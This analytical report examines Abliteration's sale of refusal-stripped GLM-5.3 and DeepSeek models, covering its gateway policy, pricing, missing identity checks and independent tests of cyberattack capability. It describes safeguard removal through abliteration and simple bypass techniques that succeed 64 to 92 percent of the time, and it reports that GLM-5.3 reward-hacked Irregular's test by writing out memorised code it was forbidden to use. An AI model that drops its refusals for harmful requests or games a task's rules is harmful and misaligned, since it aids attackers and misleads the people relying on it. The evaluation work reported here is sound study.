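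These rules cannot confirm that the "red team" in the first example has permission. In a similar example on the sales page *Use Case · Cybersecurity*, a request for a security tool includes the reference number of an authorised test, but the number is useful evidence only if the business checks it against its own records.

A business can test a policy before relying on it. In "shadow" mode the gateway records what it would have done but blocks nothing, and the business can then enforce the policy on a small share of requests. The business can also set the gateway to suspend a policy automatically when refusals suddenly rise. This is sensible if a badly written rule has started turning away ordinary customers, but if refusals are rising because somebody is trying to misuse the system, it would remove the policy when the business most needs it.

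Suppose a bank builds a chatbot on the altered model. The bank's server holds the access key, attaches the policy to every message and sends the message to the gateway. Customers type into the chatbot and don't deal with Abliteration, so they can't remove the policy's rules. If a customer asks for something forbidden, the gateway blocks the request and the bank gets a record of it. This protects the bank well, as long as it has written good rules.

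The gateway does not restrict a person who opens their own account to get something harmful. That person holds the key and can send requests to the ordinary address, which bypasses the gateway. Even if they bought the gateway, they would write its rules. The same applies to a bank employee who is tired of the bank's policy and signs up privately.

The pricing gave small customers another reason to go without the gateway's rules. In April 2026 the gateway started at $300 a month, which included 60 million tokens at the standard rate of $5 per million. A business that already used that many tokens would get the rules at no extra cost, but a small team that used 5 million would pay $25 a month without the rules or $300 with them.

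Abliteration says the gateway stores decisions and related data but not the text of prompts or answers, although the company promises security teams a "full audit trail". The customer can have these records sent to its own logging system. An investigator could then see that a user's request had matched a harassment rule at a certain time, but would need the business's own copy of the message to see what the user wrote.

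### TechCrunch's test and the missing identity checks

On 3 September 2026 the technology news site TechCrunch reported that it had tested the new model with two dangerous requests, one for code that steals passwords and one about growing a pathogen. The model complied with both.

Two requests are enough to show that Abliteration had no dependable block on either subject. They cannot show how often the model complies, and compliance does not show that the answers were correct or went beyond what a textbook contains. A tester would also have to put the same requests to unaltered GLM-5.3 to learn how much the alteration contributed.

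The company's arguments about defence justify answering requests for password-stealing code much better than requests for help with growing a pathogen. Red teams use code that steals passwords because real intruders use it, and a business needs to know whether its systems would detect it. A bank or a software company probably doesn't need help with growing a pathogen to test its defences. A researcher training a classifier to catch such requests might want examples of them, and perhaps of the answers. Such researchers are a small group of customers, and Abliteration could check them individually without inconveniencing anyone who tests web servers.

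SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a summary of TechCrunch's report, says that the company had not introduced robust identity verification, though it was working on ways to prevent violence. Payment details can usually be traced to a person, but this is a much weaker safeguard than checking customers before giving them access, and the company also offers free accounts.

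Abliteration justifies its position by arguing that identity checks are a poor way to tell legitimate use from abuse and that barriers to access could shut out smaller providers. The first argument is partly right, since proof of identity doesn't reveal what someone plans to do, and a qualified security professional can also commit crimes. But identity checks may make people behave more carefully, and they can make it harder for a banned user to return under another email address. Anthropic's programme partly addresses the objection by asking for a description of the work as well as proof of identity.

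The second reason is more about competition than safety. Checks cost money, and the expense is harder on a small company with no outside investors than on Anthropic. That would be a good argument for cheap or shared checks, but it is a weaker one for having none, particularly at a company that also does not store prompts.

### Whether defenders need such a model

Devon told TechCrunch that the aim was to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by modelling bad actors. The argument is that defenders need to reproduce an attack to test whether they can stop it, and that attackers will not wait while a provider considers an application. Some of the tasks Abliteration lists are clearly defensive, such as turning a newly published warning into rules that detect an attack. The argument is strong for such work and stronger for testing AI agents, because a test is useless if the model refuses to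 play the attacker.

Anyone with enough computing power could already run an abliterated copy of GLM-5.3 without Abliteration, so closing the service would not have taken the capability away from a well-equipped criminal group. The service makes the most difference to people who lack the hardware or skill to run such a large model. They include small security firms and independent researchers, whom vetted-access programmes tend to leave out, as well as would-be attackers. Devon shows that the firms and researchers benefit, but says little about how many such attackers there are.

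Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that demonstrates the dangers of AI to the public, expects people to use abliterated models for harm and compares the models to "sociopaths". Like a sociopath, an abliterated model may identify a request as harmful and still carry it out. But the comparison also misleads, because a sociopath has aims of their own, while an abliterated model asked to fix a server will normally just try to fix it. The danger Yoon predicts comes from the users, so the lack of customer checks matters more than the model's character.

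Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, was more concerned with government. In a post on X the day after the launch, McGuire called it "alarming" that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation, and that American technology was helping others to develop and run the models. The criticism applies to much more than Abliteration. A Chinese company trained GLM-5.3 and published its weights, and an American one removed the refusals and sold the result, so a rule for hosts in the United States would cover only the last step.

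Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor who hosts a podcast about AI, called the launch a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market in models stripped of their safeguards. Much of that market already existed. Thousands of altered models were available for download, and other companies were selling access to some of them. But Amahadeen may be right that the market will grow. Gizmodo adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some of their internal research after their AI systems had caused serious security incidents, and that less cautious companies could fill the gap. People who complain about excessive refusals are also possible customers for those companies.

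Security firms, which the product is supposed to help, were also split. TechCrunch's report included two companies that work on testing AI systems, Fabraix and Safe Intelligence. According to SC Media, some firms find abliterated models valuable for advanced red teaming, while others prefer to fine-tune an existing model themselves.

Whether a firm prefers an abliterated model or a fine-tuned one depends partly on the job. An abliterated model is ready at once and will attempt almost any kind of attack, which suits a firm whose clients all have different systems. Fine-tuning takes time, suitable examples and expertise, but it lets the firm teach the model the particular attacks it wants to imitate. If the firm uses its own computers, it also doesn't need to send a client's secrets to another company.

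## What tests of GLM-5.3 found, with and without its refusals

Removing refusals adds no skill, so how well Abliteration's August model can attack software depends on its base model, GLM-5.3. By the end of October 2026, a US government centre, Anthropic and the security firm Irregular had each tested GLM-5.3's ability to attack software. Anthropic had also abliterated the model and measured what changed.

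### A release in two stages

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August but at first kept the weights private. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would spend two weeks testing and strengthening the safeguards before publishing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, says that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. The two weeks were due to end on 28 August, and Abliteration launched its altered version on 31 August, so any strengthening of the trained refusals held it up for about three days.

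Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all of the model's improvement over GLM-5.2 to further training on the same foundation, during which "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding flaws, but its ability to exploit them grew more than the company had intended. GLM-5.3 completed 130 of the 869 exploit-writing tasks in ExploitGym when it had six hours for each, while GLM-5.2 completed 39. This is a further reason to doubt that developers can train a model to program well without also teaching it to hack.

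Accounts of the licence differ, probably because Z.ai released two related models in August under different terms. The smaller one, GLM-5.3-Flash, has the MIT licence, a short standard text that allows almost any use. GLM-5.3 has a custom licence, as IntuitionLabs notes in a comparison of the two. Under its main condition, described in noze's guide *GLM-5.3*, a company that rents out access to the model must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over any twelve months. For everyone else, the licence works much like MIT. Because the condition depends on the host's size rather than on what it does to the model, a small company can remove the refusals and sell the result without a review, while a giant cloud company needs one even to offer GLM-5.3 with its refusals intact.

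Z.ai said it had protected the model with systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen's report on the launch. The company meant these protections to distinguish harmful activity from fixing bugs, teaching and authorised testing. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights.

### How far behind the leading models

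The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released by then. It also put the model about four months behind the US frontier on an aggregate of its cyber benchmarks. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, points out that some of the American models in the comparison were available only to vetted users. For other users, GLM-5.3 may have been the strongest model available for cyber work.

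The estimate is consistent with an earlier one from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as models Anthropic had released four to seven months before it.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the scores behind CAISI's four-month estimate, which show a larger gap than four months may suggest. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 scored 9.4 percent and the best American model scored 44.4 percent. ExploitBench tests models on exploiting known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. On that test, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1 percent and the best American model scored 100 percent.

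ExploitBench needs some care, because three organisations ran GLM-5.3 on it and got very different numbers.

| Tester | What counted | GLM-5.3 | Best score among the models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Partial progress, combined over three rounds | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| CAISI | Partial progress, best of three attempts | 61.1% | 100% |
| Anthropic | Complete exploits only, every attempt | 12.2% | 13.7% |

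The benchmark divides building an exploit into milestones, and a model can earn a good deal of credit without reaching the last one. The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32 percent in CAISI's evaluation, even though it did not get as far as running code of its own choosing on any of the 41 tasks. Allowing several attempts and keeping the best also raises a score. Anthropic's figure is therefore a better guide to how often GLM-5.3 produces a working attack, while the other two are more useful for comparing models that rarely finish.

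### Fifty exploits against fifty-six

Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and restricted it to selected defenders because of its skill at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic's own benchmark tests for a control-flow hijack, in which the model takes full control of which instructions a program runs next. GLM-5.3 achieved this in 4 of 100 randomly selected tasks and Mythos Preview in 6.

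In percentages, the ExploitBench results are 12.2 and 13.7, a gap of about 1.5 points. Two equally good models would also differ a little through luck. The usual measure of how much is the standard error of the difference, which here is

√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 points. The observed gap is smaller than that. If the models were equally good and the attempts were independent of one another, a gap of at least this size would turn up in about half of all such comparisons.

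The control-flow result is weaker still. The two models had ten successes between them, and chance alone would split ten successes between two equal models six to four or more unevenly about three times in four.

Neither test therefore shows that Mythos Preview is better, but the samples are also too small to show that the models are equal. By the same kind of calculation, the ExploitBench figures are compatible with Mythos Preview succeeding anywhere from about a fifth less often than GLM-5.3 to about 60 percent more often. The control-flow test had only ten successes, so it cannot rule out even a fivefold advantage for Mythos Preview. The press often summarizes the results as "almost as good as Mythos", which describes the scores fairly but implies more precision than the tests have.

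The true uncertainty on ExploitBench may be larger. The benchmark has 41 tasks, so 410 attempts probably means ten at each. Some flaws are much easier to exploit than others, so attempts at the same flaw will tend to succeed or fail together. Fifty successes could mean that GLM-5.3 exploited five flaws every time and the other 36 never, or that it exploited most of them about once in ten tries. The difference matters to defenders, because in the second case a patient attacker with a modest budget could exploit nearly any of them. Both models faced the same flaws, though, which removes some of the luck from the comparison. Working out how these effects balance would require the results for each flaw.

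Anthropic took GLM-5.3's four successes on the control-flow test as a sign that it had crossed a threshold, because GLM-5.2 and an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored zero. Four against zero is weak evidence on its own. If two equally good models had four successes between them, all four would go to one particular model about 6 percent of the time. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also scored zero, and with four other models at zero, luck is a poor explanation for GLM-5.3's result. The ExploitBench results are consistent with this, since Kimi K3 never completed an exploit in CAISI's test and GLM-5.3 completed fifty in Anthropic's.

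The comparison with Mythos Preview also fits CAISI's less favorable estimate. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, so a model that roughly equals Mythos Preview is about four months behind. American companies had released stronger models in the meantime. According to Fasano and colleagues, trusted defenders had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable model was open to everyone. That head start helps a lot, but only with vulnerabilities for which the software's owners have issued a fix and users have installed it.

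Anthropic's researchers also worked with the models directly. One had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour overseeing it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash used public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and a second known flaw to build a working attack that combined the two. This took 20 minutes of a researcher's time and eight hours of the model's, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The researchers ran everything on isolated test systems and reported the new flaws to the browser's maintainer.

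These sessions show what is possible rather than typical, because the people running them were experts who knew which targets were promising and could tell when the model was going wrong. A novice with the same twenty dollars might get nothing. Still, the Chrome session supports the suspicion that leaving material out of the training data does little against newly disclosed flaws, since the researcher gave the model the public details.

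### Irregular's simulated attacks

Besides writing an exploit, a real attack usually involves moving between machines and getting data out. Irregular tests this with CyScenarioBench, a set of multistage attacks on simulated networks that draws on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, the model moved from one compromised application to internal services, coordinated several machines and repaired its own tools when they failed.

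Closed models did much better. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports 9 successes out of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another evaluation in which a leading closed model finished 12 of 12. The scenarios were not identical, so their difficulty may explain part of the difference, but luck is an unlikely explanation. If chance had divided the successes between GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra, a split this lopsided in the American model's favour would occur about twice in a thousand. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to be closer to the frontier in writing single exploits than in carrying out a whole attack, although the exploit-writing comparison was with an older model.

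Irregular also found that the model uses remembered code, which affects how far such scores can be trusted. In a separate test, the researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs they examined. A model that remembers the original program can notice what has changed, which is much easier than recognising an unfamiliar mistake. This would not help it find flaws that had been in the program from the beginning, which are the ones that matter outside a test. In some runs the remembered code provided an early clue, while in others it only supported a finding the model had already made, so the 80 percent figure does not show how many successes depended on memory. Irregular had seen closed models do the same.

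That test did not forbid the use of memory. In another, the researchers explicitly prohibited the model from writing out memorised code, but it repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. They called this reward hacking, meaning the model got the expected result by getting round a rule central to the task.

This matters to security teams because an authorised test has limits, such as which servers the testers may touch and at what hours, and a team that gives the work to an AI agent relies on the agent to keep to them. Irregular found the rule-breaking in the official release, which still had its refusals. An abliterated GLM-5.3 would probably break rules too, so a buyer should check for this before using the model on a client's network.

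### Anthropic's abliterated version

Anthropic's researchers then abliterated GLM-5.3. The original refused more than 90 percent of clearly harmful requests. The altered version refused about 3, 2 and 12 percent on three sets of such requests, and it did no worse than the original on science questions. Tom's Hardware gives one overall refusal rate of 6 percent, which matches the average of the three. It also gives a rate of 14 percent for an altered GLM-5.3-Flash.

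These results resemble those for much smaller models since 2024. They are the best available evidence, though indirect, of what Abliteration was selling. A science exam is weak evidence of whether an altered model writes exploits as well as before, but the small changes that earlier studies found suggest that it would.

Anthropic published an exchange in which the altered model recognised the risks of a harmful request and then complied. This is only one example, but it supports the idea that abliteration can remove a model's refusal without removing its recognition of harm.

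The alteration took about 2,200 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour) and cost roughly $4,400. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı* says the researchers had not used the technique before. Some accounts give a lower figure of $1,200, which comes from a footnote in which Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need closer to 600 GPU-hours. Tom's Hardware attributes the 2,200 hours to GLM-5.3-Flash, whereas Vonk and DonanımHaber attribute them to GLM-5.3. Even $4,400 is little for a company or a criminal group, but it is hundreds of times the $5 that Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 for a model about a tenth of the size. Part of the difference is probably due to trial and error by researchers new to the technique.

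Other developers had put altered copies online within days of the release, so for most users the greater expense is running the model. Tom's Hardware estimates that the necessary machine, with eight high-end chips, rents for about $30 an hour, and that producing 100 million tokens on it would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. The same number of tokens would cost $500 at Abliteration's spring price of $5 per million. The estimate is for a machine that handles one request at a time, and a heavy user could lower the cost by running many at once, as a host does with its customers' requests.

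Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Anthropic also ends its report by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. This interest is a weak reason to doubt the exploit counts, because anyone with the hardware can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests, and CAISI and Irregular reached compatible conclusions.

Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards" and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but did not succeed against Claude. The 100 percent figure is for the abliterated version. By Vonk's account, only one of the three techniques could be tried on Claude, because Anthropic's service does not permit the second and nobody outside the company has the weights needed for the third. Claude did resist the one that could be tried.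 The rest of the contrast arises because users can alter GLM-5.3 but not Claude, so it is weak evidence of how carefully either company trained its model to refuse. Tom's Hardware reports that the official GLM-5.3 refused plainly harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models.

Z.ai did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about Irregular's findings. At the launch, it argued for publishing the weights on the grounds that advanced tools for cyber defence should be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams, not only through a few companies with closed models. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that these capabilities can also help defenders, but the two companies disagree about whether a provider should have to check who the defenders are.

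### How much abliteration adds

The tests of the unaltered GLM-5.3 appear to contradict each other. The model refused when Anthropic openly asked it to do something malicious, but it refused none of the 13 attacks that Irregular gave it to carry out.

| Request | Unaltered GLM-5.3 | Abliterated GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tasks in simulated networks (Irregular) | No refusals | No published result |
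| Openly malicious cyber request (Anthropic) | Refused | Complied in 50 of 50 trials |
| Malicious cyber request with a simple technique (Anthropic) | Complied in 64% or 92% of trials, depending on the technique | Technique not needed |
| Sets of clearly harmful requests (Anthropic) | Refused more than 90% | Refused 2% to 12% |

The most likely explanation is a difference in how the requests were presented. A benchmark task describes a network and an objective, much like an exercise for security students, without naming a victim or stating a bad intention. Z.ai had said that it wanted the model to help with authorised testing and teaching, so by its standards a model that takes on such a task is working as intended. The same pattern appeared in other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with exploit development, as Kimi K3's did.

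If this is right, GLM-5.3's refusals depended mostly on how the user framed a request and hardly at all on the technical work involved. Abliteration would then not make the model any more willing to do attack work when the user states no bad purpose, because the unaltered model already does it. The small gain on a security task in the study that Young cites also suggests this.

Abliteration makes a much larger difference when the request is openly malicious, raising compliance from none to all. But an attacker could also use simple techniques on the unaltered model. The more effective one worked in 46 of 50 trials (92 percent), compared with 50 of 50 for the altered model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The less effective one worked in 64 percent of trials. If each try had the same independent chance of success, at least one of three tries would work about 95 percent of the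 time.

However, a model that never refuses can be more reliable on long jobs. An AI agent may work for hours without supervision, and it could refuse at any step. If a job contained ten occasions to refuse and the model complied 92 percent of the time on each, it would finish without a refusal in only 43 percent of attempts. An altered model that never refused would finish every time, if it had the skill. This reliability is useful to both red teams and criminals who want to leave an agent running overnight.

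Removing the refusals probably has its largest effect outside hacking, because a request for help growing a pathogen can't be presented as an everyday programming exercise. For such subjects, the sets of harmful requests on which refusals fell from above 90 percent are a better guide than Irregular's scenarios. TechCrunch's request about a pathogen is one example. Its request for code that steals passwords is harder to classify, because the unaltered GLM-5.3 might well have written that too if the request had looked like a security exercise.

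These results weaken the arguments of both Abliteration and its critics, at least about cybersecurity. The company says defenders need its product because safety-trained models refuse their work. But GLM-5.3, the model its product is based on, refused none of Irregular's attack tasks, and a small security firm could have rented the unaltered version from Z.ai for $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Critics say the company gives attackers something dangerous, but most of the danger was in the weights Z.ai had published. Z.ai says it screens requests and monitors use on its own service, so a model without refusals on a host with few checks mainly spares attackers effort and the risk of losing an account.

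A fairly simple experiment could test this reading by running the original and an abliterated GLM-5.3 on the same attack scenarios, describing each scenario once as an exercise and once as a crime, and counting refusals and completed attacks separately. If both versions completed the same number of attacks when these were described as exercises, abliteration would matter little to a professional tester, and its effect on criminals would depend on how many of them fail to disguise their intent.

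## The October launch: the cheaper model and what it can do

On Friday 23 October Abliteration began selling another large model, Abliterated Large Flash. The tests of GLM-5.3 are of little use in judging it, because the company made it from a model by a different Chinese developer, DeepSeek.

### The announcement

Abliteration announced the model in a short post on X, which Wright reproduced. The company described it as "our version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017" and as a cheaper alternative to its GLM-5.3-based model. It intended the model for "product owners and defenders who need access to the most cyber-capable models". The features it listed included a context window of one million tokens, image input and no retention of inputs or outputs.

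A context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, including its own answer. A million tokens is about 750,000 words of English, enough to hold the code of a fairly large program or the record of a long job by an AI agent. Wright compares the October model's window with that of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models. Abliteration's August model already had nearly the same window, according to *Abliteration*, a documentation page for LiteLLM, which is software that connects programs to many AI providers.

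The October model is the company's first large model to accept images. The August model accepts only text, although the company's standard model could already take images. A tester can now show the October model a screenshot of a login page or a network diagram instead of describing it.

Abliteration had already promised zero retention, but its pricing complicates that promise a little. The company can charge less for repeated input because it keeps a processed form of the start of recent prompts and reuses it. This caching is automatic, and customers cannot set how long the cached material lasts. It may still be consistent with the company's statement that it never writes prompts to disk, since a cache can stay in a machine's working memory and disappear soon afterwards. But a tester whose contract forbids leaving client data with a supplier should ask how long the cache lasts.

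The stated audience for the October launch was broader than in September, when the company's home page addressed specialists. It included product owners, a term that can cover anyone responsible for a piece of software.

### DeepSeek's model, not Z.ai's

Wright reproduced the post but later wrote in the same article that GLM-5.3 powers Abliteration's new model. The post is almost certainly right, because Abliteration knows which model it altered and the technical details agree with its account. LiteLLM lists the new model's context window as 1,048,576 tokens, the same as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's, and the August model's as 1,000,000. The new model accepts images, as DeepSeek's does. Customers can switch off step-by-step reasoning in both of these models, but not in Abliteration's August model.

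The mistake is understandable because Gizmodo had correctly reported in September that the August model came from GLM-5.3, and the October post mentioned GLM-5.3 again as the base of that older model. In Wright's quotation of the phrase in the body of the article, "[previous]" replaced "GLM-5.3-based", so the quotation no longer showed that the two products had different bases.

The error matters because the article goes on to describe Anthropic's experiments with an abliterated GLM-5.3. Those results concern the August model, as do CAISI's, Irregular's and TechCrunch's, but a reader would naturally conclude that Anthropic had tested something very close to the product that went on sale that day. The results cannot show how often the new model refuses or how well it writes exploits. Earlier studies of other models suggest that it refuses little, but refusal rates vary a good deal between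 models. Abliteration's model page *abliterated-model* lists a refusal rate and benchmark scores for an older product. A buyer of the new one would want the same figures, preferably next to those of the unaltered original.

The two models' licences also differ. Z.ai requires a security review from very large companies that rent out GLM-5.3. DeepSeek published V4.1 Flash in September under the permissive MIT licence, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. Abliteration therefore didn't need DeepSeek's permission to sell an altered version, and neither would a much larger company.

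### Why the base model is cheap to run

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, whereas a conventional language model uses all of them. Most of its weights belong to small subnetworks called experts, and a router chooses a few of these for each token. According to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from the project behind vLLM, a popular program for running models, the router picks 6 of 384 experts, and one more expert handles every token. The name "expert" is slightly misleading, because training determines what each one does, and its role seldom matches a subject such as chemistry or law.

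The main part of the model has 552 billion weights, but it uses only 8 billion to read a token and 16 billion to write one. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights in use, so writing a token takes about one thirty-fifth as much computation as it would in a conventional model of the same size.

The model uses less computation per token to read a prompt than to write a response, because only the first 20 of its 40 layers have to process the prompt. This suits AI agents, which read far more than they write. The model also stores a compact record of the text it has processed, at 890 bytes per token. The record for a full million-token prompt takes up less than a gigabyte, so one machine can handle many long jobs at once.

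However, the design reduces computation much more than it reduces memory use. The next token might need any of the experts, so the host has to keep all of them loaded in memory. The model has another 197 billion weights in lookup tables for short sequences of tokens. The whole download is about 510 gigabytes. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) estimated that running it would in practice take a machine with eight high-end chips. vLLM's guide includes setups with four such chips, or two of the newest, if the lookup tables go into ordinary memory.

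The low price per token depends on the host spreading the cost of a machine over many customers. Someone who rents a suitable machine alone also pays for the hours when it is idle.

### The update of 17 October

The 1017 in the base model's name refers to DeepSeek's 17 October update, released six days before Abliteration's launch. The update changed the model's weights but not its design. It also made answers shorter, which lowers the cost of a job because customers pay for every token the model writes.

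The table gives DeepSeek's scores for both versions, with its figures for GLM-5.3 as a comparison.

| Test | V4.1 Flash, September | V4.1 Flash, October | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks at a computer's command line) | 31.2 | 42.3 | 37.9 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 74.2 | 77.0 | 66.9 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (writing a whole program from a description) | 64.0 | 68.2 | 58.0 |
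| AutomationBench (multistep office work) | 54.8 | 60.5 | 48.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (expert questions) | 36.8 | 42.6 | 42.0 |

The largest gain was on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the new version completed about a third more of the work. This matters for security because testers and intruders both do much of their work by typing commands, reading the results and deciding what to try next. The update also put the model ahead of GLM-5.3 on that test, so the cheaper product is not weaker in every respect.

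Customers may see somewhat lower results. DeepSeek ran these tests at the highest reasoning setting, at which the model writes the most before answering, according to the company's description of the September model, which the host DeepInfra reproduces. Yotta Labs reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis measured 27 percent for the September version on Terminal-Bench 4.0, about four points below DeepSeek's figure. The highest setting also costs more because reasoning counts as output. DeepSeek's technical report says that a setting of 60 to 80 out of 100 keeps most of the accuracy for well under half the tokens.

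### The price of one job

Abliteration charges $1 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens for the new model, according to LiteLLM, which checked the company's published prices on 26 October. By then the August model cost $3 for input and $5 for output. Comparing the new prices with the company's older flat rate of about $5 per million tokens therefore overstates how much a customer saves by switching.

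Suppose a security team gives an agent a job that uses 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens.

| Model and seller | Input, per million | Output, per million | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abliteration, flat rate of spring 2026 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $55.00 |
| Abliteration, August model at October prices | $3.00 | $5.00 | $35.00 |
| Z.ai, unaltered GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $18.40 |
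| Abliteration, Abliterated Large Flash | $1.00 | $2.00 | $12.00 |
| DeepSeek, unaltered V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.30 | $1.20 | $4.20 |
| DeepSeek, unaltered V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 | $2.10 |

DeepSeek's peak hours are roughly the Beijing working day, Monday to Friday, so a team in the United States would pay the off-peak price for most of its working day.

The new model costs about a third as much as the August one, and less than GLM-5.3 with its refusals intact. Abliteration's standard model already cost $1 for input and $3 for output, but its context window was a quarter the size of the new model's. The launch brought the price of a large, long-context model down to about that level.

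Caching can lower the bill much further. If 9 million of the 10 million input tokens repeat earlier material and are all read from the cache, the job costs $3.90 with the new model and about 78 cents at DeepSeek's off-peak rates. An agent that keeps resending the same history could come close to this, although repeating a prompt doesn't guarantee the discount. Web searches cost an extra $8 per thousand.

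With or without caching, an Abliteration customer pays five or six times DeepSeek's off-peak price. At the peak prices in Merge's catalogue, nine sellers of the unaltered model would charge between $1.82 and $4.20 for the example job without caching. Those prices presumably cover the sellers' machines and staff, so at least $7.80 of Abliteration's $12 comes from something other than the cost of running the model.

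Part of the premium may reflect the promise not to keep prompts and the higher costs of a small host whose machines are not always busy. Altering the model is a one-time expense. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic spent about $4,400 on altering the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. If Abliteration spent the same amount, the extra $7.80 would cover it after about 560 such jobs. Most of the premium is probably what customers will pay to avoid refusals.

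This price difference gives an honest customer a good reason to use the altered model sparingly. A security team can send its routine work to an ordinary host and use Abliteration only for requests the ordinary model refuses. If one job in ten needed the altered model and the other nine ran at DeepSeek's off-peak rate, the ten jobs would cost $30.90, compared with $120 if Abliteration handled them all.

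### Zero successes in a hundred attempts

Tom's Hardware reported that the base model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero on Anthropic's test of control-flow hijacks. This is the best direct evidence about its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 of 100 tasks on the same test.

If DeepSeek's model also faced 100 tasks, its score of zero is compatible with any true success rate up to about 3 percent, by the usual 5 percent threshold. A model with a true success rate of *p* fails all 100 tasks with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. This probability is about 37 percent when *p* is 1 percent, and falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 percent.

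Tom's Hardware's wording may mean that the model also scored zero on ExploitBench, on which GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts. A zero there would be much stronger evidence of a real difference, because a model as good as GLM-5.3 would almost never fail that many times in a row.

Price also matters, because an attacker can afford more attempts with a cheaper model. If each attempt used as many tokens as the example job, it would cost $35 with the August model and $12 with the new one. At a 4 percent success rate, the August model would need 25 attempts on average, or $875, for each hijack. The new model would match that cost at a success rate of 1.4 percent, and a model with that rate would fail all 100 tasks about one time in four. The test therefore doesn't rule out that the new model is the cheaper way to get a working exploit, though it makes this less likely.

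Results on another test, CyberGym, look very different. The model is given faulty code and a description of a known flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. According to DeepSeek's figures, republished by Yotta Labs, the September version of V4.1 Flash scored 88.1, while GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 84.5.

The two results are compatible because the tests measure different stages of an attack. A model can be good at triggering a flaw but very bad at using it to take control. Triggering a flaw often only makes a program crash. To take control, the attacker usually has to get round several protections and put the right data in the right place in memory.

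An administrator who wants to know whether a server is vulnerable needs only an input that triggers the flaw, and the new model is probably well suited to writing one. It is less useful to a red team that has to demonstrate a complete takeover of a well-protected browser. The zero does not mean the model would fail at every kind of hacking, though. Some flaws in web software let an outsider run commands directly, without manipulating the program's memory, and triggering such a flaw is most of the attack.

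The score of zero might also underestimate the product Abliteration sells. Anthropic published its results on 29 September, so it must have tested the version from before the October update. An update can make a model much better at hacking without changing its design, as happened between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. DeepSeek's update was smaller, and its gains on general computer work may not carry over to exploits, but the updated model could still score differently.

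The other reason is that an unaltered model can fail a hacking test by refusing to take part. In that case, removing the refusals would raise the score without adding skill. This probably explains little of the result, since other Chinese open-weight models have readily attempted such tasks.

On this evidence, the company's phrase "most cyber-capable models" fits the August product better than the October one. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model a week after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. The October model seems strongest at programming, long tasks and triggering known flaws, and its price lets a customer try many times.

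### After the launch

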